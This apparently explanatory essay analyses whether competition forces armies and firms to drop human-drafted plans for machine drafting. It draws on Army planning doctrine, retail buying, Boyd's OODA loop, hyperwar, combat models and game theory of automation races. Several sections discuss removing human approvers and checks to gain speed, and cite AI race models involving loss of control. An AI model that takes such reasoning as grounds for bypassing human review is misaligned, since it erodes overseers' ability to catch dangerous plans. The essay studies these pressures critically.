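# Competitive pressure to drop human-drafted plans in military and commercial settings

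## Who drafts a plan, who checks it, and why rivals matter

Armies and companies both use written plans to set out what they mean to do, with which people and resources, in what order and by when. For most of history people wrote all of these plans, but software can now write many of them. An armed force or firm may prefer to keep its human planners. But if a rival uses software that produces plans faster or better, the organisation could lose battles or customers to that rival, and may feel that it has to give those planners up. It is still unclear how strong this competitive pressure is and where it applies, and there is evidence on several sides.

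The drafter is the person or machine that writes the first full version of a plan. The approver is the person who accepts, edits or rejects a plan that someone or something else drafted. People usually divided the work this way long before computers. A general seldom writes out the orders, and the head of a retail chain seldom picks the individual televisions. Machine drafting therefore changes the drafter's side of an old working relationship.

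### Two plans, from goal to execution

The US Army plans its larger operations through the military decision-making process, seven steps that a commander and staff work through together. *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), an Army handbook for staff officers, describes the steps in detail. In one of its sample missions, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers must secure a road so that humanitarian supplies can move along it.

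A brigade receives its order from the headquarters above it. The brigade's staff send a short warning to subordinate units so they can start preparing, then list the order's stated and implied tasks, the constraints, the known facts, and the assumptions that stand in for missing facts. From this they write a proposed mission statement for the commander to approve. The commander then supplies the "commander's intent", three to five sentences on the purpose of the operation, its key tasks and the situation it should leave behind. The commander also gives planning guidance, which names options the staff should examine and any the commander will not accept. Commanders at brigade level and below write the intent themselves, but at higher headquarters, where several planning efforts run at once, the staff sometimes draft it.

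The staff then develop courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans, usually offered to the commander as alternatives. Each COA starts as a concept of which unit does what, where and why, and the staff add detail until they can present it as a map sketch and a written statement. They war-game each COA, with an intelligence officer playing the enemy commander. After that, they compare the COAs against criteria, such as expected casualties, that the commander approved before any COA existed, which makes it harder to choose criteria that favour a preferred plan. The scoring still needs care because, according to the handbook, one simple ranking technique can end up treating a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty.

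At the approval step, the commander may pick a COA, modify one, reject them all and have the staff start again, or give the staff a different one to analyse. The staff expand the chosen COA into a full operation order. The commander also approves the order, and the officers who run current operations then take it over.

All this is slow. When time is very short, the Army's standard remedy is to let the commander ask for a single course of action, often an intuitive one, war-game it mentally and pass it to the staff to refine. So even with no machine involved, human planners under pressure already consider fewer alternatives to save time.

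A retailer's buying plan follows a similar path. *Assortment Planning* (Kök, Fisher and Vaidyanathan, 2006) describes how the American electronics chain Best Buy made one. Planners began with last year's sales in each product segment and adjusted for trend, down for traditional cameras and up for digital ones. They corrected the forecast using what they had learned from trade shows, vendors and competitors. They set goals for sales, margin and market share, divided up shelf space and purchasing money, and decided how many products each segment would carry. A buyer then chose the products. In flat-panel televisions, the available sizes, screen types, resolutions and vendors gave 2,520 possible models, of which the chain might carry 82. The buyer chose those 82 through a largely manual process, keeping several vendors so that the chain could bargain on price.

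It is easier to see who approves the plan on its financial side. In the workflow in Oracle's *Retail Merchandise Financial Planning Cost Cloud Service User Guide*, a planning manager sets targets for a department. A planner builds a plan of sales, markdowns, stock and deliveries to meet them, checks the margin, and submits the plan to the manager. Carrying out the plan then means buying within it. According to LibreTexts' *Retail Buying Organizations*, during the season the buyer must also stay within the "open to buy", the amount left to spend given the sales and inventory plan.

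Planners using Oracle's software rarely start from scratch, though. The software can "seed" the plan with last year's figures or a forecast, which the planner then edits. Even a crude machine-supplied starting point can influence the finished plan, so the software also offers a blank option for planners who don't want last year's figures to shape the new plan.

### Four ways to divide the work with a machine

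Put a more capable machine into either process and there are four main ways to share the drafting and the checking.

The oldest way to make a plan is for one person to write the first full version and another to approve it. Computers may still draw the maps and add up the figures.

In critiquing, a human still drafts the plan and a program looks for faults in it. The idea dates from the era of expert systems, programs built on rules taken from human specialists. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes how the user proposes a decision or course of action and the program then reviews it against the known circumstances, suggests improvements, points out risks and indicates alternatives. Irandoust (2006), in a report for Canada's defence research agency, defines critics as programs that work from a description of the problem and the user's partial or final result. The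 brigade's officers, for example, would sketch their own plan for the road, and the program might warn them that their supply trucks cannot keep up with it.

A critic needs something to judge the draft against, so critiquing can overlap with drafting. Some of the programs in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* work out their own solution to selected parts of the problem, compare it with the user's, and decide whether the difference is worth raising. Such a program can already draft at least part of a plan. Its owner has chosen to use that draft only to check the user's, but an owner who feared a faster rival could let the program do the drafting instead.

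*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a newer, related approach called "evaluative AI", in which the machine need not recommend anything. The decision-maker picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it, perhaps alongside a competing one. The machine may also filter out unlikely options or generate new ones, so it can still do some of the drafting. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls this kind of support "pre-conclusive" because the person still reaches the conclusion. The approach responds to a concern that people given a finished recommendation may rely on it too heavily, or ignore it when they should not.

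Machine drafting with human approval reverses the order, so the machine writes the plan and a human chooses among its options or edits them. The human's part ranges from that of a commander who takes apart three machine-written courses of action and rebuilds one to that of a manager who simply clicks "accept", and an organisation chart does not show the difference.

Finally, a machine can draft a plan and act on it without anyone reading it first. A modest example is a stock system that writes next week's order and sends it straight to the supplier. The military extreme is what John Allen and Amir Husain call hyperwar, in which human decisions almost disappear from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop).

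### Drafting has levels

Real systems do not always fit one of these arrangements, because different drafters can write a plan's concept and its detail. A clear example is CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which Kott, Budd and colleagues built for US Army planning and describe in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016). A human enters the concept, the electronic equivalent of the sketch and statement, usually with 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as having a certain task force attack along a certain route to finish off an enemy battalion. CADET breaks these tasks into up to 500 detailed actions, assigns units to them, works out routes and timings, and estimates losses, supplies and the enemy's likely reactions. The planner can then revise the concept and run CADET again, or edit the detail directly, before the commander compares the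 results.

Working out the detail takes the most labor. For a division of about 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons, Kott and colleagues estimate that doing it manually takes a staff of three or four between two and eight hours. They acknowledge that CADET cannot produce much of a strategy by itself, and that the quality of its plan depends heavily on the concept it receives. A person therefore drafts the concept and CADET drafts the rest. That division of work could shift, since other researchers were already working on software to generate the concept.

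Retail planning divides in much the same place. Kök and colleagues observe that retailers put most of their energy into splitting space and money between categories, and usually leave the choice of specific models to a more junior buyer. Academic researchers who treat retail planning as a mathematical optimisation problem have mainly worked on the buyer's choice. A chain could have a machine choose the 82 televisions and still have people decide how much of the shop to give to televisions.

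Planning at each level also depends on the level above. The detail of a division's order includes its brigades' missions, and each brigade starts planning from its mission. If a machine writes that detail, the brigades' officers are drafting plans for tasks that a machine wrote. An organisation can truthfully report that it keeps human drafters and mean any of several different things.

### Why anyone wants human drafters

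The first reason concerns the commander's intent, which shapes the options from the beginning through guidance, criteria and much informal conversation with the staff. A machine works from what someone has managed to tell it. Human staffs also misread their commanders, so this is a difference of degree, and it may shrink as machines get better at asking questions.

*ATP 5-0.2-1* says the military decision-making process is meant both to produce a plan and to help commanders and staffs understand the situation. Officers who have argued over where the enemy will counter-attack have some idea what to do when the attack comes from somewhere else, while someone who has only read a good plan may not. Canter (2026), drawing on experience as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, argues in *Automating the Action Officer* that too much automation wears away the critical thinking of an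 organisation's staff and breaks the chain of human accountability. An approver might learn just as much by questioning a machine's draft closely, but that depends on approvers actually doing so.

The reason most relevant to approval is that approvers see only the options in front of them. The manager who reviews the buyer's 82 televisions does not see the 2,438 that the buyer left out. A commander can formally reject every COA, but then the staff must begin again, and the enemy may not wait. Whoever drafts the options therefore makes much of the choice before the approver sees them. Machine drafting could still give the commander more control if it produced six real alternatives where a hurried human staff may bring only one. It would give very little if the six were minor variations on a single idea.

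### The competitive claim in three premises

None of these reasons helps much if keeping human drafters means losing. A competitor that keeps them while its rivals automate is a holdout, and the claim that holdouts cannot survive rests on three premises:

1. Machines draft plans faster than people do, or draft better ones.
2. Faster or better drafting gives an organisation an advantage over its rivals.
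3. The advantage is large enough that a holdout loses.

The claim needs all three, and each could fail while the others hold.

Whether machines draft faster or better depends on the level of drafting and on what they are compared with. A machine might be excellent at detail and mediocre at concepts. It might easily beat a human working alone but barely beat a human with a machine critic, which a side that keeps human drafters can still use. Trials by the US Air Force have compared human and machine drafting directly, but some of the case for automation starts from the strain on human planners. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue that faster movement and longer-range sensors and weapons have enlarged the area that planners must consider, and that human planners are struggling to cope. That strain is a reason to want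 a better planner, but it doesn't show that anyone has one. They report that several countries are developing automated course-of-action planners, and add that secrecy makes it hard to tell how well these work.

Better drafting may not give an advantage over rivals, because drafting is only one stage of the work. If the brigade's fuel arrives at dusk, having the plan ready at ten instead of noon gains nothing. Canter divides staff work into five stages (request, assignment, analysis, finished paper and implementation) and warns that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. The hours saved in drafting may then be spent waiting for other stages. But Canter also calls it "a dangerous failure to adapt" to leave Pentagon staff officers doing essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1956.

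Even a real advantage in planning may be too small to defeat a holdout. A shop with a slightly worse buying plan but a much better location can stay in business for decades, and an army with a slightly worse plan may hold better ground or have twice the troops. A firm can also lose some market share and carry on, whereas a beaten army may get no second chance. The third premise could therefore be true in some wars and false in most markets. The reverse could hold if small disadvantages in planning steadily lose firms business while other factors decide wars. Where all three premises hold, no competitor can keep human drafting on its own and survive, so the practice would last only if rivals agreed to keep it or the law required them to.

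## The argument from decision speed: OODA loops and hyperwar

The best-known argument that those who keep human-drafted plans will lose is about speed. A machine may draft in one minute a plan that takes a human staff twenty, so the side with the machine acts sooner, and the side that acts sooner wins. People who make this argument usually cite John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who spent much of his retirement briefing officers, politicians and academics on why some forces beat others.

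### What Boyd argued

Boyd first worked out the idea for air combat. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, starts with a pilot's need for an aircraft that can gain and lose energy faster than its opponent and turn more tightly, so that the pilot can choose when to fight. The important quality is how quickly the aircraft can change what it is doing, not its top speed. Boyd then extended the idea to whole armies, arguing that to win, a side should run through its OODA loop at a faster tempo than its enemy or, "better yet", get inside the enemy's loop.

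Suppose Blue seizes a bridge at noon and Red's staff need four hours to plan a counter-attack. By three o'clock Blue has left the bridge and cut the road behind Red's headquarters. When Red's plan is ready at four, the bridge no longer matters, however good the plan is. After a few rounds of this, Red's commanders can no longer form an accurate picture of the battle. Boyd expected such an enemy to over-react to some events and under-react to others until its organisation fell apart, with its own confusion causing most of the damage.

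Drafting falls in the middle of the OODA loop. The brigade's staff orient when they analyse their mission, and they prepare the commander's decision when they write and compare courses of action. Saving a minute in drafting therefore shortens the loop by a minute, provided no other step takes longer.

### Hyperwar

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, took this reasoning to its limit in "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. According to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), they imagined swarms of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for a human decision.

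In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen expect people to provide "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, execute, adapt and make thousands of individual decisions with no further input. In the brigade, the commander would still set the intent, but software would do nearly everything that the staff now do with it.

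Husain and Allen argue that people decide slowly, get tired and can attend to only so much at once, whereas software is easy to copy, so a force could have almost as much decision-making capacity as it had hardware to run it on. They apply this to the military principle of concentration, that a small force can beat a larger one if it masses where the enemy cannot reinforce in time. Finding such a place means working through many ways the enemy might resupply and reinforce. They think machines could do this ordinary planning work fast enough, and coordinate the attack closely enough, for a small force to repeat this until it had neutralised a much larger one.

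Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, warn that if the United States lags in adopting these technologies, it will decide and adapt more slowly than its opponent, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* similarly concludes that, in military staffs, the search for fast and reliable options may remove people from many procedures.

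The argument is that drafting takes time, machines can remove most of that time, a shorter loop lets a side act before its enemy can respond, and an enemy who never catches up is beaten. Allen and Husain support it mainly with reasoning and imagined battles, and Husain had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument could still be right, but each step needs checking.

### Orientation and speed

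In the popular version of Boyd's theory, the faster side wins. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* says, a little more carefully, that victory goes to whoever reaches "the best decisions first". But the best decision may not be the first one, and Boyd also said a good deal about what makes a decision good.

*Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a reconstruction of a briefing that Boyd kept revising until about 1991, calls orientation the most important part of the loop. Orientation is the set of images and impressions through which people understand the world. It comes from their heritage, culture, past experience and current circumstances, and it shapes what they notice, how they decide and what they do. A commander who misunderstands the battle will only make the wrong move sooner by speeding up the loop.

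Boyd also warned that speed can harm the side that has it. Rapid and varied action leads to confusion and eventually chaos if a force lacks harmony and initiative. A force that has harmony but acts slowly becomes rigid and predictable. In his account, harmony comes from people with different skills facing many situations together until they see things in similar ways and trust one another. Boyd treated speed largely as a product of this shared orientation, because people who have it save time by leaving a great deal unsaid.

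Boyd's main example was the German army of the Second World War. He quotes General Günther Blumentritt, who credited the army's methods to officers who had received exactly the same training over long years of peace, and held that every minute ahead of the enemy was an advantage. Boyd valued speed, but his list of lightning campaigns counts Germany's offensives in Russia in the summer of 1943 and in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 as failures, so a fast army with a shared outlook could still lose.

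Grant Hammond, who edited *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, says that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle and that it grossly oversimplifies his idea. In Boyd's last sketch, from 1995, orientation also guides action directly, without passing through the decision step. For example, a well-drilled unit can respond to an ambush before anyone has written a plan for it. Holdouts can therefore also gain speed by training people to need fewer plans.

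Boyd complained that the US military answered its command failures, such as the evacuation of Saigon, with more sensors, computers and displays when the real trouble lay with people. This does not make him an opponent of machine drafting, because he was describing the equipment of the 1970s and 1980s, which moved information around and did not write plans. His theory implies that a planning machine needs a sound picture of the situation that fits with everyone else's, but it does not rule out a machine having one.

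### A mathematical model of the lead

In *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023) expressed the idea of being ahead in the loop in equations. They began with Frederick Lanchester's classic model of battle, in which each side loses fighters at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers multiplied by the enemy's effectiveness. They split effectiveness into a physical part, for weapons, and an organisational part, for decision-making.

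To picture the organisational part, imagine each decision-maker as a hand moving round a clock face, where one full turn is one OODA loop. Each hand has its own natural speed. It is also drawn towards the hands of colleagues, and it tries to stay a chosen distance ahead of the hands of the enemy it faces. The organisational effectiveness of the two sides is then:

Blue: O_B × (1 + sin Δ) / 2

Red: O_R × (1 − sin Δ) / 2

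O is a side's internal coordination. It equals 1 when all its hands point the same way and 0 when they are spread evenly around the clock face. Δ is Blue's average lead over Red, measured as an angle. When both sides are perfectly coordinated and neither leads, each scores 0.5.

If both sides have a coordination of 0.95 and Blue leads by π/6, Blue is a twelfth of a turn ahead, or five minutes in an hour-long loop. Blue's effectiveness is then 0.95 × 1.5 / 2, or about 0.71, which is three times Red's 0.95 × 0.5 / 2, or about 0.24.

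Now suppose Blue increases its lead to π/4, or seven and a half minutes in the same hour, but rushing lowers its officers' coordination to 0.45. Blue's effectiveness falls to about 0.38. Red's coordination is still 0.95, but it is now further behind, so its effectiveness falls to about 0.14. The ratio is about 2.8, which leaves Blue slightly worse off relative to Red than it was with the shorter lead.

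That fits Boyd's warning about rapidity without harmony, but coordination had to fall a long way to produce this result. If Blue's coordination had stayed at 0.95, its longer lead would have raised the ratio to 5.8. Blue does worse than before only if its coordination drops below about 0.49, roughly half its starting level. Under these equations, a slightly longer lead can make up for a fair amount of internal disorder.

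The model itself can also produce such a collapse. Ahern and colleagues simulated two forces, Red and Blue, each with 2,100 fighters and 21 decision-makers. In one version, a force that suffered losses tried harder to stay ahead of its enemy's loop. In one run of that version, Red's decision-makers focused so heavily on Blue that they fell out of sync with each other. Red's organisational effectiveness plunged and its strength drained away. In a run of the basic version, the two sides kept overtaking each other, each doing more damage while it was ahead, and Red won because it had got ahead first. Even in this model, then, a higher natural speed does not guarantee a lasting lead.

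None of this shows that a lead is valuable in a real war, because Ahern and colleagues assume its value and do not test it. The assumption is strong, since the formula sets Red's effectiveness at zero when Blue leads by a quarter of a turn, whatever weapons Red has. In Lanchester's model, an army needs four times its enemy's effectiveness to fight evenly against twice its own numbers. With equal weapons and coordination, Blue could get that fourfold advantage from a lead of about 37 degrees, or just over six minutes in an hour-long loop. It is hard to believe that a six-minute lead would generally make up for being outnumbered two to one.

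In a related model, the same lead has a much smaller effect. In *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*, McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022) multiply each side's power to reduce the other by a factor of (2 + sin Δ) / 2 or (2 − sin Δ) / 2. A lead of π/6 then gives a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 3.0, and no lead can give more than 3. Alexander Kalloniatis worked on both papers, so even closely connected researchers have used very different values. McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that validating such models, including their own, is a challenge. The models help show how speed and coordination might trade off, but a general can't use them to work out how much advantage an extra minute gives.

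### The bottleneck

The lead a force could gain from machine drafting depends on how long the rest of the decision cycle takes. In one military trial, human planners spent about 19 minutes drafting. A machine that took one minute would be about 19 times faster, but the force would still need just as long to gather reports, choose a plan, send out orders and move.

Cutting 18 minutes from a 60-minute cycle shortens it to 42 minutes, so the force can complete about 1.4 times as many cycles in the same period. Cutting 18 minutes from a 24-minute cycle shortens it to 6 minutes, so the force can complete 4 times as many.

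But someone should probably read the machine's plan before the force acts on it, so the table adds ten minutes for a human check, on the assumption that the original cycles already include any checking of the human draft.

| Arrangement | Longer cycle | Shorter cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts in 19 minutes | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Machine drafts in 1 minute | 42 minutes (1.4 times as fast) | 6 minutes (4 times as fast) |
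| Machine drafts, then 10 minutes of extra human checking | 52 minutes (1.15 times as fast) | 16 minutes (1.5 times as fast) |

In the longer cycle, the check uses more than half of the time saved, so the force is only about 15% faster. A better machine would hardly help, because even an instant draft with no check would leave 41 minutes of other work. In the shorter cycle, the force still completes 50% more cycles in the same time. If the check took 18 minutes, neither cycle would be any faster.

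A force could also use the saved time to improve its plans instead of acting sooner. A staff that gets a draft in one minute could spend the other 18 examining more alternatives and still finish when it used to. Better plans could give it as large an advantage over a holdout as speed would, but this argument differs from Boyd's and from Allen and Husain's, and it depends on whether the machine's plans really are better.

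### Prediction, judgment and understanding

Even a much shorter decision cycle helps only if it produces good plans. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction is filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment is deciding how much each outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the demand for human judgment, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

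How far machines can take over a task depends on whether there is plenty of data and whether people can say clearly what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do well in logistics and administration, which usually meet both conditions, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, which often meet neither. They place planning in between, with plentiful data but difficult judgments, and recommend that people and machines do it together.

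They also doubt that machines will bring quick victories. If one side's software becomes very good at one kind of problem, a clever opponent changes the problem, perhaps by feeding the software false data, adopting unfamiliar tactics or attacking public support for the war. AI-enabled wars could then drag on without a clear result. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), adds that war may lack the good data and clear judgment on which commercial AI relies.

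This makes a good case for keeping human judgment in planning, but it is less clear that the drafter has to supply it. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves point out that when people can specify their judgment in advance, a machine can apply it to many situations. A brigade commander already approves the criteria for comparing courses of action before any exist, and could give the same criteria to a machine.

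A plan contains hundreds of smaller trade-offs that no one thought to specify, such as whether a company should take an exposed road to save an hour. Human drafters notice at least some of these trade-offs because they have to decide them to finish the plan. A machine decides them too, but the person approving the plan may never learn that there was a choice to make.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably replace people, or even assist them, in understanding a strategic situation. Johnson thinks the popular version of the loop leaves out most of what Boyd meant by orientation. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, but war keeps producing situations with no close precedent, and the enemy tries to break the patterns. Human commanders can reason from thin evidence to a plausible explanation and change their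 approach.

Part of this criticism is dated, because Johnson had in mind systems trained on fixed data for narrow tasks, and newer systems cope far better with unfamiliar problems. The point about the enemy holds up better, since an opponent can study a planning machine and look for situations it handles badly. But an opponent can also study a human staff and exploit its habits.

Johnson cites research in which people deferred to machines more as the work became more demanding, stressful and rushed. Machine drafting saves the largest share of time in short, hurried cycles, which is also when officers are most likely to approve the plan with little scrutiny. They might cut the ten-minute check in the table to two minutes. The cycle would then take 8 minutes instead of 16, but the force would have little reason to trust the plan.

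The understanding that staff gain by drafting a plan may help them notice sooner when one of its assumptions fails. Planning a battle together is one of the shared experiences that could give officers the common orientation Boyd wanted, although he did not single it out. Their subordinates may then be able to act sensibly before new orders arrive. On this view, staff regain some of the 19 minutes later in the battle.

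It is unknown how much of the time spent on human drafting is recovered later. A machine can produce a fresh plan in another minute, so the human staff's advantage would have to come from spotting trouble early and needing fewer new plans. A force could also have its officers draft plans in exercises and let machines draft in war, but the officers would then understand planning in general better than the plan they were carrying out. Ahern and colleagues' model cannot measure the advantage of human drafting, because O only measures whether decision-makers are at the same stage of the loop. Machine drafting could raise O by letting every unit receive its orders at the same moment, while leaving people with a poorer grasp of the plan.

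### Why a human step becomes the limit

Supporters of automation have a good reply to the bottleneck arithmetic, which is that the rest of the cycle will get shorter too. Drafting takes 19 minutes of the 60-minute cycle, and everything else takes 41. If a force automates its sensors, reporting and orders so that the 41 minutes shrink to 5, the cycle falls to 24 minutes. Drafting then rises from about a third of the cycle to nearly four-fifths, so human planners become the main source of delay even though they draft as quickly as before.

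Automating one step creates pressure to automate the next. A force with machine drafters and a ten-minute human check has a 16-minute cycle, while a rival that skips the check has a 6-minute cycle and is more than two and a half times as fast. An organisation that gives up human drafters to keep pace should expect the same pressure to give up human approvers.

Something similar is already happening in computer security. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a human had to be in the loop a few years ago because AI tools could only suggest targets. Software can now carry out an attack from beginning to end. The article cites a 2025 warning by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron that AI systems could eventually find weaknesses and launch attacks faster than any human defender can respond.

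One reason to be careful about extending this to war in general is that the other 41 minutes may not shrink so easily. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that automating one part of the military decision cycle has tended to strain other parts, often creating more work for the people there. Better sensors, for example, produced more information than staffs could easily interpret, and headquarters grew. Faster drafting could similarly mean that people spend longer coordinating units whose plans change more often.

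Boyd's argument requires a side to be faster than its enemy, which is a lower standard than being as fast as possible. If Red needs an hour to respond, Blue can get inside Red's loop with a 16-minute cycle that includes a human check. Removing the check to cut the cycle to 6 minutes might add little, especially if Blue's own troops cannot carry out new orders that often. The check becomes dangerous when the enemy has removed its own and can act at the faster pace.

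### Where planning time matters most

Boyd observed that every level of command has its own loop, and that the loops are longer at higher levels because commanders there have more to consider. The importance of planning time therefore varies by level.

The fastest combat decisions leave no time for a person or a machine to write a plan and have someone approve it. A ship's defences, for example, may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so their software follows rules that people can write and test months earlier. Extreme speed in combat can therefore remove people from the loop without removing them from drafting, as long as events stay within what the drafters foresaw.

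The speed argument is strongest when events have gone beyond the prepared plans and there are only minutes or a few hours to make new ones. For example, a target may move while aircraft are on their way to it, or a brigade may find that the enemy has blocked its road. Drafting then takes up a large part of the response time, and a late plan may be worthless. The argument is also strong for defending a computer network, because the defenders can carry out a plan without waiting for trucks or troops to move.

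The gains are smaller at higher levels of command. Kott and colleagues estimated that working out a division's plan in detail by hand took two to eight hours. If the division works to a 24-hour cycle, removing all eight hours would make it 1.5 times as fast, and removing two would make it about 1.1 times as fast. Even these figures may be too high, because they assume that each step waits for the one before. Real staffs usually draft tomorrow's operation while today's is under way, so a quicker draft may not bring the next attack forward at all. It would still help if the plan had to change overnight, and it would give the brigades more time, since they cannot finish their own plans until the division's order arrives.

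Drafting seldom delays a whole campaign. A campaign plan may take weeks to write, but moving troops and ammunition across an ocean and winning political consent often take longer, and staffs write many such plans in peacetime. Campaigns also involve the hardest judgments, and a government deciding whether an objective is worth thousands of lives gains little from receiving the plan a day earlier.

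Johnson argues that a force cannot confine the effects of automation to the tactical level, because small decisions in battle can have large strategic consequences. If machine-planned brigades change course every quarter of an hour, the commanders of the division above them may feel they have to speed up too. Boyd's answer to mismatched tempos was to let lower units move quickly within a slower, larger pattern, free to act without waiting for the level above. A force organised this way could let machines draft its short-lived tactical plans while people still draft the campaign plan they serve.

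## When one competitor can keep human drafters: models of competition

An organisation deciding whether to keep its human planners has to consider how it would fare under each choice its rivals might make. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, shows that modest changes in the stakes can make keeping human planners the best choice when rivals drop theirs, even if it would otherwise be a losing one.

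### Three games

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep human drafters or automate. If both keep them, each gets a payoff of 3. If both automate, each gets 2, because both have paid for the software and lost some of the understanding that comes from drafting, and neither has gained an advantage. The table gives three versions of what happens when only one side automates.

| Game | Both keep human drafters | Both automate | Lone automator | Holdout |
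|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 2 each | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 each | 2 each | 2.5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 each | 2 each | 4 | 2.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by automating, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps human drafters, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both sides therefore automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both kept human drafters. Talking alone doesn't help, because each side does best if it promises to keep human drafters and then breaks the promise.

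The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Automating alone now yields only 2.5, so a side that is sure its rival will keep human drafters has no reason to automate. But a side that expects its rival to automate should do the same, since 2 is better than 1. Both sides keeping human drafters and both sides automating are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

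In a stag hunt, a side will keep its human drafters if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. If p is the chance that the rival keeps its drafters, keeping one's own has an expected value of 3p + 1(1 − p), and automating has an expected value of 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Keeping them is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds, so a side that puts the chance at 50% will automate. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which summarises the standard games, likewise describes mutual defection as the less risky choice in a stag hunt, because each player fears that the other will defect.

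In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) defines the game by the order of a player's payoffs, from best to worst: being the only aggressor, mutual restraint, giving way to an aggressor, and mutual aggression. Here a holdout facing an automated rival gets 2.2 and would get only 2 by automating too, so it is right to hold out even though it earns far less than its rival. Once one side has automated and the other hasn't, neither gains by switching. But each would rather be the one that automates, so both may rush to do it first.

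Rivals who want to know which game they are in therefore need to check whether a competitor does better by automating alone than when nobody automates, and whether a holdout would gain by automating too once its rival has. If both answers are no, say with payoffs of 2.5 and 2.2, keeping human drafters is best whatever the rival does.

All three games also assume that both sides are better off if neither automates, which may be false. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each, so at first there is no dilemma. The dilemma comes from a risk of losing everything, which builds up over the game. Over a whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their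 chance of escaping that loss. Unsafe development therefore leaves both players worse off only if the risk is above about 13%.

The same test applies to plans. If machines draft better plans without losing anything important, two rivals that both automate might get 3.5 each, and they would have no reason to regret dropping their human drafters.

### What decides which game it is

War often looks like a prisoner's dilemma because an army's strength matters mainly relative to its enemy's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Suppose ψ is 1, human planning gives a capability of 1, and machine planning gives 1.5. Two armies that both use human planning each score 0. If only one automates, it scores 0.5 and its opponent scores −0.5. If both automate, each scores 0 again.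 Each side therefore gains by automating, whether or not the other does, but if automation has any drawback, both end up worse off than they started.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, puts a defence minister in a similar position. The minister does best by speeding up work on autonomous weapons while the rival actually limits its own. But real ministers have to guess their payoffs, which the writer of a scenario chooses.

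A contest becomes a stag hunt if winning it alone is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this is true of a race to build artificial superintelligence. A technology powerful enough to be worth racing for also brings the greatest risk of war, loss of control and damage to democracy, so states should prefer cooperating to racing. The argument could carry over to planning in a nuclear crisis, where a machine-drafted plan that escalates too fast may ruin the state that uses it as well as the target. It is much weaker for a brigade's supply convoy, where a bad plan loses only some trucks. Business examples are harder to find, because a rival that gains little from automating seldom does much harm to a company that keeps human drafters, unless the rival's software starts a price war.

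Chicken fits only if the competitor that keeps human drafters has something secure to fall back on and would recover little by automating late. For example, the first shop to automate may win over the customers who care most about price. A second shop would have to compete for those same customers if it automated, but it can keep the customers who already prefer it by staying as it is. An army that is protected by mountains and has no plans to attack anyone may be in a similar position.

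### Many rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

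Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In a contest between planners, s could stand for how much human drafting and checking an organisation keeps, if that work takes time and catches dangerous mistakes. The games above allow only two choices, whereas s can take any value in a range, so an organisation can give up human work a little at a time.

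Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and if µ/(en) is above 1, the teams take every precaution. Adding rivals lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so has a smaller expected loss from lowering its safety, while the expected gain stays the same.

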